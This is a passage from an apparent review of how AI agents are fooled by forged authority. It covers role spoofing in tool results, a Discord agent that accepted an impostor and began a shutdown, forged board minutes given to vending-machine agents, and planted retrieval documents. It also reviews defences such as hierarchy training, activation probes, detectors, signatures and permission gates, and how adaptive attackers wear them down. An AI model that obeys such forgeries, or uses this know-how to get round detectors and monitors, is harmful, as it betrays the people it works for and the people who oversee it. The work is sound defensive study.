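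Edelman and colleagues inserted the forged text into tool results unaltered, which gave the attacker more freedom than many real tools would. Those tools return text in a structured format that rewrites line breaks and quotation marks, which can spoil the imitation. With AgentDojo's normal format, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 (86.6% as often as a real request) but not on Opus 5. With JSON, another common format, it was about 83% as effective as a real request on both models. Changing the format can therefore stop a particular forgery, but it isn't a reliable defence.

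The comparison with a real user shows the most that a perfect disguise could achieve, but measuring what the disguise adds would require injecting the same request without it. Leong's result with the casual colleague suggests that some models would have obeyed an undisguised request too, especially in the simple tasks, where the request looks harmless.

Even so, Claude Sonnet 5 never followed Leong's forged override notices but carried out the forged user's request in nearly every simple task. Part of the difference may be that deleting a folder is more alarming than forwarding an email. The rest may come from the hierarchy itself, which trains a model to distrust a stored note that claims high authority but gives it no reason to distrust its own user.

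### How does a model work out who is speaking?

To separate the effects of style and layout, Edelman and colleagues gave models a conversation, picked a snippet from it and asked whether the message containing the snippet was a tool result. In one version, they pasted several real messages from different senders into a single message, so the style was misleading but the layout wasn't. In the other, they filled the messages with random web text and added fake layout, so the style gave no clue.

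Models differed in which cue misled them more. Fake layout fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading style hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 made more errors with misleading style than with fake layout. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they are stronger evidence that models use both cues than of how much weight each model gives them.

A small mathematical model, built by the same researchers, illustrates how the cues can combine. Each word *x* gets a score

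ℓ(*x*) = log [*P*(*x* | user) / *P*(*x* | tool)],

which is positive if users write the word more often than tools output it. Let *C* be an average of these scores over the end of the latest message. Let *r* be +1 if the nearest marker that the model accepts names the user, and −1 if it names a tool. In simplified form, the model then computes

*z* = (1 − *w*)*C* + *wr*,

where *w* is the weight on layout, and it attributes the message to the user if *z* is positive.

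Suppose *w* is 0.5 and an attacker writes a tool result so much like a user's message that *C* is 0.8. With the genuine tool marker, *z* is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the model narrowly attributes the text to the tool. If the attacker adds a fake user marker and the model accepts it, *z* becomes 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and the model attributes the text to the user. Copying both style and layout is therefore more effective than copying either alone.

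A model could avoid this by putting enough weight on layout and accepting only genuine markers. Edelman and colleagues prove that a network with just two layers can do so, so the task isn't too hard for a large model. But ordinary training doesn't reward a model for learning the difference, because when the training conversations contain no fake markers, a model that accepts fakes gives exactly the same answers as one that rejects them.

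In one experiment, very small models trained on artificial conversations first learned to identify a message's sender mainly by its style. After further training on messages with misleading style, they resisted imitated style but became vulnerable to fake layout. Forgeries that combined both still worked.

The same thing happened with Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized model that both cues fooled completely at first. After training against misleading style, it answered correctly every time on new examples of that attack. But it was still wrong every time when fake layout copied the model's own format, and right only 36.2% of the time on other fake layouts. Training against fake layout fixed that weakness but did not help with misleading style. Training a model to resist one form of imitation may therefore leave it almost as vulnerable to the other.

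Edelman and colleagues asked two open models who had sent the injected text. The models attributed it to someone other than the tool when the injection had fooled them into acting, and correctly to the tool when it hadn't. This supports the idea that role confusion causes the obedience, and the researchers used the finding to build a detector.

### A changed display name

Impersonation has also worked on agents running outside a benchmark. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent on the chat service Discord with one owner. Someone else told the agent that he was its creator, then changed his display name to match the owner's. In the same channel, the agent noticed that his user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, was not the owner's, and it refused his requests.

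The same person then opened a new private channel under the owner's name. This time the agent accepted him as the owner based only on the name and the tone of the conversation, and began preparing to shut the system down. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, credits the study to Shapira and others and describes it as a two-week exercise in a live laboratory. Maiti calls the result of this attack a full compromise of the agent's identity.

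The agent gave a stranger's words the authority of the person it worked for, which is the same kind of error as in role spoofing. This attack involved no document or tool result, and the impostor didn't need to imitate any hidden markers. The agent had just shown that it could make the right check. *Agents of Chaos* suggests putting the owner's user ID in the agent's system instructions, so that the agent has a fixed reference to check against in every channel.

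This case shows that an agent can reject an impostor and then accept the same person in a new conversation, where it sees no sign of the earlier attempt. An impostor at the hospital could likewise start a new chat after the assistant turned him down. A single case doesn't show how often a changed name would work.

### Forged company papers

Late in 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* let an AI agent run a vending machine in its offices. The agent, Claudius, was based on Anthropic's Claude and handled stock, prices and sales, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313*. After staff talked it into giving things away, Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. Seymour stopped the free promotion, and for a while Claudius rejected requests for discounts.

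According to the *Journal*'s story, carried by To Vima, a journalist then produced two forged documents. One was a PDF that described the business as a public-benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, whose mission included fun for the newspaper's employees. The other contained minutes that named people in the office chat as board members. The forged minutes also recorded that the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and temporarily halted all for-profit sales.

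Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that both agents accepted the papers as genuine. The business ended with a loss of more than $1,000, but the forgery can't explain the whole loss, because Claudius had also bought and given away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine.

The papers invented a board above Seymour and used it to take away Seymour's power to say no, which went further than attaching an important name to a request for free snacks. Like Leong's note about raised permissions, they supplied an authorisation that lifted an existing rule. Instead of requesting 20 mg, a forger at the hospital might similarly send the assistant a notice that pharmacists no longer need to approve dose changes.

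## Can training and filtering make models discount forged authority?

Training and filtering can make a model much less likely to follow forged instructions, but they do less to protect it against false information. After OpenAI trained one of its models to rank instructions by source, paid testers got it to break its rules on 12% of tasks, down from 36%. In another experiment, a filter that removes planted instructions cut the success rate of attacks on an agent's goal from 15.0% to 2.4%. The success rate of attacks that misstated the facts fell only from 18.6% to 12.1%.

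### Teaching a model whose instructions to follow

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) described in *The Instruction Hierarchy* how OpenAI first trained a model to rank instructions. For instructions the model should follow, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces and placed them at different levels of the hierarchy. They then trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at the top level. For instructions the model should ignore, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them.

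To cover web search, they trained a second model to write instructions that misled the first one when inserted into search results. They then trained the first model to give its original answer anyway. This training treated every instruction in a search result as one to ignore, which is safe but crude, since a user may well want an assistant to follow the steps on a web page.

The training made GPT-3.5 Turbo 63% better at resisting attempts to extract its system message. Its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety rules) rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also started to ignore or refuse some harmless requests.

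Models released later in 2024 still ranked instructions badly. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, gave six of them contradictory formatting rules, such as a system message asking for at least ten sentences and a user asking for fewer than five. When given only one rule, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When two rules conflicted, they followed the system's rule in only 9.6% to 45.8% of responses, depending on the model. The two OpenAI models did best, and when GPT-4o acknowledged a conflict, it followed the user's rule only 0.7% of the time. The user requests in these tests were harmless, so the figures probably understate how well the models resist real attacks.

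OpenAI's more recent method uses an attacker that adapts during training. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-Mini simple rules, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN. An attacking model wrote a lower-ranking message, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it based on the result. A short program then checked whether GPT-5-Mini had kept the rule. They used programs instead of a grading model because training can teach a model to exploit the grader's mistakes.

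After training, average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection against agents, which uses a fixed set of attacks, it rose from 44% to 100%. The trained model also did better on the test closest to impersonation, in which attacks insert a fake system message that gives the attacker authority.

The training made GPT-5-Mini worse on some measures. Its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%, and its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Guo and colleagues also trained it on harmless requests that look forbidden, counting a refusal as a failure. When they left these out, the model's helpfulness score on sensitive requests was 61% instead of 77%. A developer who trains only on attacks may therefore get a model that refuses too much.

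Other researchers are refining the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a five-level hierarchy and a training method that penalises serious violations more heavily.

Training a model to follow an instruction hierarchy more reliably also makes a successful disguise more useful to an attacker. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that this training gives privileged labels more influence, so labelling text correctly becomes a security requirement. Role spoofing exploits the same obedience without changing any label. Edelman and colleagues found that training Qwen3.5-27B against misleading style left it vulnerable to misleading layout, and vice versa.

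### Why doesn't the hierarchy cover false facts?

Guo and colleagues define the hierarchy mathematically. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the set that the instructions at level *i* allow, counting down from the system message. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that set is not empty, and otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁.

In other words, the model follows a lower instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher one. Suppose the invented hospital's system message forbids doses above 10 mg without the director's approval. If a transfer letter orders 20 mg, the assistant can't follow both, so it should ignore the letter. Taken literally, the formula would also have the assistant obey the letter if no higher instruction forbade the change. OpenAI's *Model Spec* avoids this by giving tool output no authority unless someone delegates it.

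Suppose a planted guideline states that the maximum is 20 mg. It contains no instruction, so its *C* contains every possible response and the formula changes nothing. If the hospital has told the assistant to answer from the stored guidelines, the assistant complies equally well by answering 10 mg or 20 mg.

Hierarchy training can reward a model for believing what it retrieves. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, a user asks whether a basketball team won. One search result contains an order to email the user's conversation to an attacker, and another gives the score as 121–105. The correct response ignores the order and reports the score. If the attacker had instead published a false score, the hierarchy would have given the model no reason to doubt it.

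*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) speculates that models sometimes trust tool results more than they should because, in training, the output of a search or a program is usually a better guide to the truth than the user or the model's memory.

### Attacks that change the facts instead of the goal

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 90 cases in which an agent does ordinary work, such as settling a dispute between a buyer and a seller. In one case, the platform's order record authorises a refund of $899.99, and the buyer's evidence contains planted text meant to raise the refund to $1,074.99. The planted text gives a different reason in each version of a case, but the harmful outcome it is meant to produce stays the same.

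The study tested five models, first without a defence and then with a filter called an isolator. The isolator uses the agent's own model to check each tool result and remove instructions that conflict with the user's request. The table shows average attack success.

| What the planted text misrepresents | Example | No defence | Isolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Issue a refund of $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
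| The rule | Policy adds repair costs to refunds | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A smaller refund will trigger a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available actions | The system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a record | The $899.99 leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | The authorised total is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The isolator removes planted orders more reliably than planted text that looks like ordinary information. On the two models that Zhang and colleagues examined more closely, it completely removed 78% to 85% of attacks on the goal, but only 26% to 34% of those that misstated the facts or the meaning of a record. The models had the same weakness. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted an attack on its goal, it identified the text as manipulation 69% of the time, and it did so least often for false facts and misread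 records.

The success rates are low partly because the user specified, in every case, which record or procedure should settle the question. A nurse who asks for a maximum dose is unlikely to add that only the pharmacy committee's guideline counts, so the hospital assistant would have less guidance on which source to trust.

Zhang and colleagues propose that a filter should also check whether a source has the authority to decide the matter. A buyer can't set the platform's refund policy, so the agent should disregard a buyer's claim about it, however factual it sounds. This rule is sensible, and it would prevent another clinic's transfer letter from changing the hospital's dose limit. But it doesn't stop a notice forged in the pharmacy committee's name, because the committee has the authority to set the limit. To apply the rule, the assistant has to identify who wrote the notice, and the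 attacker has falsified that information.

*IH-Benchmark* (2026) similarly treats the decisions of an authenticated permission checker as having delegated authority when a system tells its assistant to follow them. But a document that only claims to contain such a decision gains no authority by arriving in a tool result.

### Checking whom the model takes for the sender

Role spoofing is easier to detect than a false fact because the software always has a record of which channel a message came through. If it could also determine which sender the model attributes the message to, it could raise an alarm when the two don't match.

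Edelman and colleagues first tried to detect injections by quoting part of an earlier message to the model and asking whether the user had sent it. On 1,000 conversations with injections, this caught every one. But when the attacker added a line telling the model always to attribute messages to a tool, detection fell to 25% for Qwen3.5-27B and to zero for Gemma 4 31B.

Their better method reads the model's activations with a linear probe. For each token *t* in a tool result, the probe computes

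*s*ₜ = *w*·*h*ₜ + *b*,

where *h*ₜ is the list of activations and training sets *w* and *b*. Take a high score to mean that the model treats the token as something other than tool output. The detector flags the message if its highest-scoring token exceeds a threshold, so an attacker can't hide a forged request by surrounding it with harmless text.

Edelman and colleagues trained the probes on conversations filled with random tokens. Random text has no style, so a probe can learn only how the model represents the sender. The training data contained no attacks, yet these probes worked better than the ones they trained on real injections.

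For both models, the probes detected more than 99% of successful role-spoofing attacks with no false alarms, and adding the line that defeated the first method made no difference. The clean test set had 2,156 examples, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.14%. At that rate, a hospital assistant that opens 10,000 documents a day might raise up to 14 false alarms daily, which staff could probably handle. The test excluded attacks that failed to fool the model in eight attempts, which is reasonable for a detector of role confusion.

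The tests did not include attacks tuned against the probe. The method also detects only role spoofing. If a letter orders 20 mg in a physician's name and the model correctly recognises it as a letter, there is no mismatch, even if the model follows the order. A planted guideline would go undetected for the same reason.

A probe only reads activations, so it can't make the model worse at using genuine expertise, as removing an authority direction could. Only the developer of a commercial model can run a probe on it. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic already uses linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5. The model still carried out every forged request in their simple tasks, but it is unclear whether Anthropic's probes were running at the time.

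### Detectors that read the text

A detector that reads only the text can be added to any model, but the ones Liu and colleagues tested did badly on forged authority in long documents. They ran nine detectors on papers, CVs, emails and code, with and without a planted note that claimed to be from someone in charge. The table gives the range across the four tasks for six of the detectors.

| Detector | Clean documents flagged | Attacks missed |
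|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-based | 0% | 100% |
| DistilBERT-based | 100% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |

The first two are useless here because one flags nothing and the other flags everything. Attention Tracker looks better, but if one letter in a thousand were forged, it would flag at least 230 genuine letters for each forgery it might catch. PIShield, which also uses a model's activations, is the most practical of the six because it raised no false alarms, although it missed 85% of the attacks in emails.

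Liu and colleagues also tested six defences meant to stop the model from following a planted note, all on Llama 3.1 8B or a version of it. Warning the model, marking off the document with delimiters and repeating the original task at the end each left the attack still working at least 90% of the time. Meta SecAlign 8B, a version of the model trained to ignore injected instructions, still followed the note in 40% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. PromptLocate, which finds the planted passage and cuts it out, worked best, reducing the attack's success rate to between 32% and 56%.

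PromptLocate relied on a separate detector, DataSentinel, to decide which documents to clean. DataSentinel flagged 54% to 100% of uncontaminated documents, so the system would also search many genuine letters for passages to cut. In a hospital, removing the wrong sentence could be as dangerous as leaving in a forged one.

On three older benchmarks with short texts, attacks had succeeded at most 1% of the time against Meta SecAlign 8B and PromptLocate. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to document length and say they used the same combination of simple tricks in both comparisons. But their averages for long documents (78% for Meta SecAlign and 45% for PromptLocate) exactly match their averages for the forged-authority note. The attack may therefore have differed as well as the length, in which case some of the damage came from the note's persuasive content.

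### Filtering retrieved documents and taking a vote

Retrieval systems can compare several documents, a defence unavailable to an agent reading a single letter. RobustRAG has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers, in effect by a vote.

When the hospital assistant retrieves the planted notice and four genuine documents, three that give a limit of 10 mg and one that gives no limit, it answers 10 mg by three votes to one. If the attacker plants three notices and the retriever returns all of them, only two places remain for genuine documents. Even if both give 10 mg, the assistant answers with the forged limit by three votes to two.

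In general, the attack succeeds when the retrieved documents include more forgeries than genuine documents that contain the right answer. If only one genuine document answers the question, a single forgery creates a tie.

Reading documents separately should also weaken a forgery that explains away the others. A notice claiming that 10 mg is the old limit has less effect when the model doesn't read it alongside the guideline. But the model then can't combine facts from different documents, and a vote is slow to reflect a genuine change of limit.

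TrustRAG filters out groups of suspiciously similar documents, then has the model compare the rest with its own knowledge before answering. A lone forgery has no near-copies, so the second step has to catch it. That step resembles AstuteRAG, against which AuthChain attacks still succeeded 29% to 41% of the time.

Yang and colleagues tested both systems on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B, a reranker and five planted documents per question. The table shows attack success and the average time per question.

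| Attack | Reranker only | With RobustRAG | With TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 34.8% | 28.8% | 21.8% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 27.2% | 24.4% | 18.8% |
| Forgery in an authoritative tone | 63.0% | 62.4% | 36.0% |
| The same, tuned to the reranker | 72.2% | 69.2% | 48.0% |
| Time per question | 2 seconds | 15 seconds | 10 seconds |

RobustRAG hardly helped against the strongest attack. The paper's retrieval scores imply that about 4.2 of the five documents the model received were planted, too many for any vote to overcome. A test with one planted document per question would be fairer. TrustRAG did better, perhaps because five forgeries on one question tend to resemble each other. Even so, the system answered only 26.0% of questions correctly under the strongest attack, versus 37.4% with the reranker alone and no attack.

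Two filters that need less computation did little to stop the attacks. One rejects documents with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly. Perplexity averaged 55 for the forgeries and 32 for the genuine documents, but the ranges overlapped so much that any cut-off would miss many forgeries or reject many genuine documents. The other rewords the user's question before the search so that it no longer matches the wording the attacker copied. This lowered the strongest attack's success rate only from 72.2% to 63.8%.

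If a forgery gets through, the hospital can still try to trace the wrong answer to its source. The simplest way is to remove one document at a time and ask the question again. If only one notice was planted, removing it should return the answer to 10 mg, which identifies that notice as the source. But if three planted notices contain the same false information, removing any one of them may change nothing, so the investigator would have to remove documents in groups. Tracing can stop the next nurse from getting the same wrong answer, but only after someone has noticed the first error.

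### Can a model check the citation?

So far, none of these filters has checked whether the claimed authority is real. Yang and colleagues developed DarkCite, an attack that attaches invented references to harmful requests. As a defense, they proposed a system message that tells the model to verify the reference and consider whether the content could do harm. They report that this raised the average share of attacks that the models resisted from 11% to 74%.

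That is a large gain for an instruction that takes almost no effort to add, although about a quarter of the attacks still worked on these models, which date from 2024 or earlier. Some of the gain probably has little to do with references. A model that considers harm may refuse a dangerous request even if the cited paper exists, but this would not protect anyone from a false dose limit, which looks harmless.

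A model without a search tool can judge a reference only by its memory and by how plausible the reference looks. It may accept a well-made fake and reject a genuine paper published after its training. A program that looks the reference up can do better. Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers register along with the title and authors. One of the forged references that Yang and colleagues print includes a DOI, so a program could quickly check whether that DOI belongs to the named paper.

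But a forger can pass this check by citing a real paper that doesn't support the claim. Half of the citations in AuthorityBench came from a different field than the claim they accompanied, and all of those that counted as "real" would pass a test of whether the publication exists. To catch them, the system has to fetch the paper and compare it with the claim. A language model could do this, but it would need access to paywalled papers and would have to understand them, and the papers could be wrong or out of date.

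No public register lists a hospital committee's notices, so only the hospital's own records can show whether the committee raised the limit to 20 mg.

### When attackers adapt to the defence

A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may fail once attackers can see what works and try again. Guo and colleagues tested this with 127 remote workers, who revised their attacks on GPT-5-Mini as they went. For most combinations of model and task type, successful attackers shared a $510 bounty. In the last version, a second copy of the model checked each response for broken rules.

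| Version | Tasks on which an attack succeeded | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hierarchy training | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
| After training, with monitor | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

The training clearly helped, since the workers tried harder and succeeded less often. The monitor's benefit is less certain, because broken tasks fell from about 31 of 265 to 19 of 268, a difference that could be partly chance.

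Guo and colleagues also trained a model to attack the finished version of GPT-5-Mini, rewarding it whenever it got GPT-5-Mini to break a rule. The attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing. The monitor slowed the climb but didn't stop it. On fixed attacks, extra safeguards of this kind had added little robustness to the trained model and made it less capable, so a developer who tested only fixed attacks might have left the monitor out.

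These results come from OpenAI's own tests of a small model, which used simple rules such as keeping a password secret. They may not apply to its largest models or to an agent that reads forged letters. The perfect score on OpenAI's internal injection test isn't directly comparable because the tasks were different, and it isn't very reassuring because that test used a fixed set of attacks.

Zhang and colleagues ran a more limited test of adaptation, rewriting their planted texts for up to three rounds to make them harder for a separate detector to notice. In the two models they examined most closely, attacks on the agent's goal remained among the easiest to detect, so the isolator's trouble with false facts wasn't just due to how the texts were worded. However, they tuned the texts against the separate detector, not the isolator, and an attacker with access to the isolator might do better.

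A low success rate per attempt also offers less protection when an attacker can try many times. If each forged letter had a 0.4% chance of working and the attempts were independent, there would be a 33% chance that at least one of 100 letters worked (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰). In Guo and colleagues' test, the same calculation predicts that 52 attempts would break 19% of tasks, but the workers broke only 11.7%. Their successes apparently clustered on certain tasks, so 33% is probably too high for most rules and too low for a few.

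## What does checking identity outside the model solve?

When software outside the model checks who is asking and decides what they may do, an impostor can't gain permissions by convincing the model that a forged title is real. When Leong tested such software, it rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records. But it can't assess whether a permitted action is a good idea, and planted instructions still led to permitted deletions in 31 of 42 trials.

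### Signatures, tokens and a gate

Since the 1970s, security engineers have placed a small trusted program, called a reference monitor, between the people who request actions and the things they want to act on. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, regard it as settled that ordinary deterministic code, rather than the model itself, should authorise a model's actions.

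In the invented hospital, the first step is to sign the guidelines. When the pharmacy committee issues a guideline *m*, its software combines the text with a secret key *K* to compute a short code called a tag:

*t* = HMAC(*K*, *m*).

HMAC is a standard function whose output, the tag, nobody can feasibly predict without the key. Before the assistant reads a guideline, separate software recomputes the tag and discards the document if the result differs from the attached tag. The attacker's 20 mg notice fails this check because he has no key to produce a valid tag. If he changes 10 to 20 in the genuine guideline, the old tag no longer matches. The tag should also cover a date and a serial number, or he could resubmit a genuine guideline that the committee had since withdrawn.

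The second step is to give the assistant a narrow permission. The nurse logs in with her staff card and PIN, and the hospital's permission system issues a token, a record that other software can check. The token allows one change to one patient's order for one drug, up to 10 mg a day, within the next ten minutes. It stays in the hospital's software and is never passed to the model.

Finally, a gate checks every tool call before it runs. It allows the call only if the token is genuine and current and covers that action, patient, drug and dose. If a forged transfer letter persuades the assistant to order 20 mg, the gate blocks the order because the token covers only 10 mg. The gate doesn't process the letter or the conversation, so a user who claims to be the consultant on call can't influence it.

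The hospital needs both the signatures and the gate. The gate can't stop the assistant from telling a nurse that the limit is 20 mg, because an answer isn't a tool call. But signing keeps the planted notice from reaching the assistant, and unlike a text filter, a signature check doesn't depend on how the notice is worded.

### What Leong's monitor stopped

In Leong's spoofing trials, some agents deleted files because a stored note told them to. Leong then built an external monitor and tested it on an agent that could delete files from a real set of folders. Leong ran nine scenarios 50 times each on each of three models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), for a total of 1,350 trials.

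| What the agent's software received | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, replayed or unsigned record | 750 | All rejected before the model ran |
| Signed text asking for a deletion, no token | 150 | 123 attempts, all blocked |
| Signed text and a token, target outside the token's scope | 108 | 83 attempts outside the scope, all blocked |
| Signed text and a token, target inside the scope | 42 | Files deleted in 31 trials |
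| Deletion approved by the owner, with a token | 150 | Files deleted in 120 trials |
| Request to list or archive files | 150 | Unrequested deletion attempts in 3 trials, all blocked |

Leong compared the folders before and after each trial and found that the agent had never removed a file outside a token's scope.

This result shows that the software follows its rules, but not that it would withstand a determined attacker. A program that compares two tags rejects a mismatch every time, so repeating the same forgery 150 times adds almost no evidence beyond the first attempt. An adaptive attacker would look for a stolen key, an unsigned channel or a mistake in the code instead of continuing to submit bad signatures.

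Leong found two such mistakes. An earlier version of the gate checked only a file's written path. In the new trials, Leong put a link in the permitted folder to a folder outside it. The old check would have allowed all 34 attempts to delete through the link, and files outside the scope would have been deleted in 28 of 36 trials. The new check follows the link before deciding, and blocked all 34 attempts. A gate for drug orders could fail in a similar way if it compared the numbers but ignored the units.

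The second mistake was that the monitor rejected old records but accepted one dated ten minutes in the future, because the record's age was negative. An attacker would still have needed the signing key to exploit this. Leong found the flaw with a set of 473 attacks, but 440 of them never reached the gate, so the set is weak evidence of robustness.

Signing only the agent's memory would also leave a gap, since an attacker could put the same forged order in a tool result. In a separate experiment with 37 models, Leong simulated a check on every channel by replacing unsigned text with a notice that verification had failed. When the attack consisted only of a forged memory record or tool result, none of the 10,245 responses included the forbidden action. In two other scenarios, some models took the forbidden action even after the attacker's text was removed. GPT-4.1-mini took it every time the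 remaining conversation only asked it to proceed with scheduled maintenance. A gate could block these actions, which filtering the input can't prevent.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its own permissions. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 after an incident with a compiler that was allowed to write to a protected directory. A user told the compiler to save its output to a billing file in that directory, and it overwrote the billing records.

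In Leong's 42 trials, the attacker's text asked the agent for a deletion in one folder. An intermediary with a valid key had signed the text, and the agent's software already held a token for deleting files in that folder. The agent complied in 74% of trials, and it carried out the owner's approved deletions in 80%. The harness had cut off some of Claude's longer responses, and with a higher length limit the figures rose to 86% and 96%. The gate worked correctly throughout, but its rules could not distinguish an unwanted deletion from a wanted one.

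The same thing could happen on the ward. Suppose a patient with weak kidneys takes 5 mg, and a forged transfer letter gives the dose as 10 mg. The nurse's token allows up to 10 mg, so the gate lets the order through.

A narrower token would help. If the nurse asks for 6 mg and the token permits only that change, the letter can't change the dose to 10 mg. But someone then has to specify every action in advance, which removes much of the reason for having an assistant. CaMeL, an earlier system that Leong discusses, separates the agent's plan from the data it reads, so a letter can't add a step. The letter might still supply a false value for a step the nurse requested.

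Bhatia and Neuman argue that no check can fully close this gap. There is a definite answer to whether an order is below 10 mg, but not to whether it is what the nurse meant, even afterwards. Her later feedback shows what she was willing to accept, which may differ from what she meant. Bhatia and Neuman recommend reporting a pass or fail for the rules separately from an estimate of her intention that states its uncertainty. The system should require more confidence when an action is hard to reverse. Asking the nurse to confirm every order may not be safer, because people who see constant warnings learn to click through them.

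### Dialogue must never create identity

A confused deputy misuses a real permission. Abbas and Xu are concerned with an earlier error, in which a model invents an identity by accepting a user's answers to its own quiz. Their rule is that text from a user or a model must never create or change an authenticated identity. For any update based only on such text,

identity after = identity before.

Only an external login system may change a user's recorded role. Abbas and Xu propose storing the role with its issuer, the strength of the identity check and an expiry time, and preventing generated text from changing the issuer or strength. A hospital's record might show that the staff directory identified a user as a nurse by card and PIN, and that the role expires at the end of her shift. If the assistant writes in its notes that she is the consultant on call, the access check does not use that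 note.

A correct quiz answer isn't tied to a particular person, so harder questions wouldn't solve the problem. Existing standards cover the necessary steps. Abbas and Xu point to the US government's digital identity guidelines and to OAuth, a widely used method for giving one program limited access to another.

Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that summaries can omit the fact that nobody verified a permission, so each permission should include its verification status as structured data.

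### Nine agents at a healthcare company

In *Caging the Agents* (March 2026), Maiti describes a security design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. It has four layers:

1. A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can reach on the computer it runs on.
2. A separate program holds the passwords and access keys and adds them to outgoing requests, so the agent never has them.
3. A network filter lets each agent contact only the addresses on its list.
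4. A wrapper around each incoming message gives the sender, channel and time, and labels quoted text, display names and tool output as untrusted.

The first three layers limit the damage after an impersonation succeeds, for example by preventing a deceived agent from sending patient records to an attacker's server. They wouldn't stop the agent from ordering 20 mg, because a prescribing agent needs access to the prescribing system, and they don't identify anyone.

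The wrapper is the layer meant to catch an impostor who changes his display name, as in *Agents of Chaos*. The agent's software writes the wrapper, so the impostor can't edit it. But the model still has to follow an instruction to trust the wrapper over everything else, and Maiti calls this the most brittle of the four layers. A gate that read the sender's ID directly wouldn't depend on the model.

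Maiti tested very little of this. On 11 March, an auditing agent scanned all nine machines for exposed keys and badly set file permissions. It found four serious problems on three of them, including 12 keys in one agent's startup file, and fixed them the same day. The scan didn't test whether an impostor could fool the agents. Maiti also reports that labelling untrusted text made agents less likely to follow injected instructions, but gives no figures.

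The claims about attacks come from comparing the design, on paper, with the eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos*. Maiti counts nine as directly mitigated, but the table supports only eight, because one case describes agents helping each other and needs no defence. The company also had not finished migrating to the full four-layer system. It had put a basic version of the message rules in place, but not the sandbox or the separate key holder.

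### Checking a qualification

A login system can identify the user as a pharmacist only if someone has checked her qualification. The hospital can look up her licence in the professional register, confirm that it is current and compare the name with her photo ID. It has to do this before creating her account, and again later because a regulator may suspend her licence. The assistant then never needs to ask for a licence number, which an impostor could copy.

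A digitally signed credential can replace some of the work of checking identity. The regulator uses a private key that only it holds to sign a statement that a person is a registered pharmacist until a certain date. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An HMAC tag is less suitable because checking it requires the same secret key as producing it, so one careless hospital could expose the whole system to forgeries.

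Someone could still copy the signed statement and present it as their own. To prevent this, the credential can name a second key, locked inside the pharmacist's own card or phone, and the hospital can have that device sign a new random number. The hospital then knows that the person presenting the credential has her device. It also has to check that the regulator hasn't withdrawn the credential since signing it.

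### Who qualifies for vetted access?

AI companies use similar checks to decide who gets more help with risky but legitimate work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, relaxes some safeguards for approved security professionals. OpenAI runs an equivalent called Daybreak.

| Programme and tier | Who can apply | What applicants need |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie; organisations also give registration details |
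| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of professional security testing, plus stricter controls such as background checks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, and a review involving the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | For individuals, a paid plan, a physical security key and an identity check |
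| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Approval after a review of the organisation and its intended use |

Under Anthropic's published requirements for its Red Team tier, a testing firm can qualify with one strong piece of evidence, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for reporting a software flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough.

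OpenAI gives broader criteria, including identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity generally. For individuals, OpenAI requires a security key whose private key can't leave the device. When the user registers it, the device must supply signed information about which device model it is. This makes the account harder to steal but doesn't show that its owner is a security expert. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that the identity check includes a government ID.

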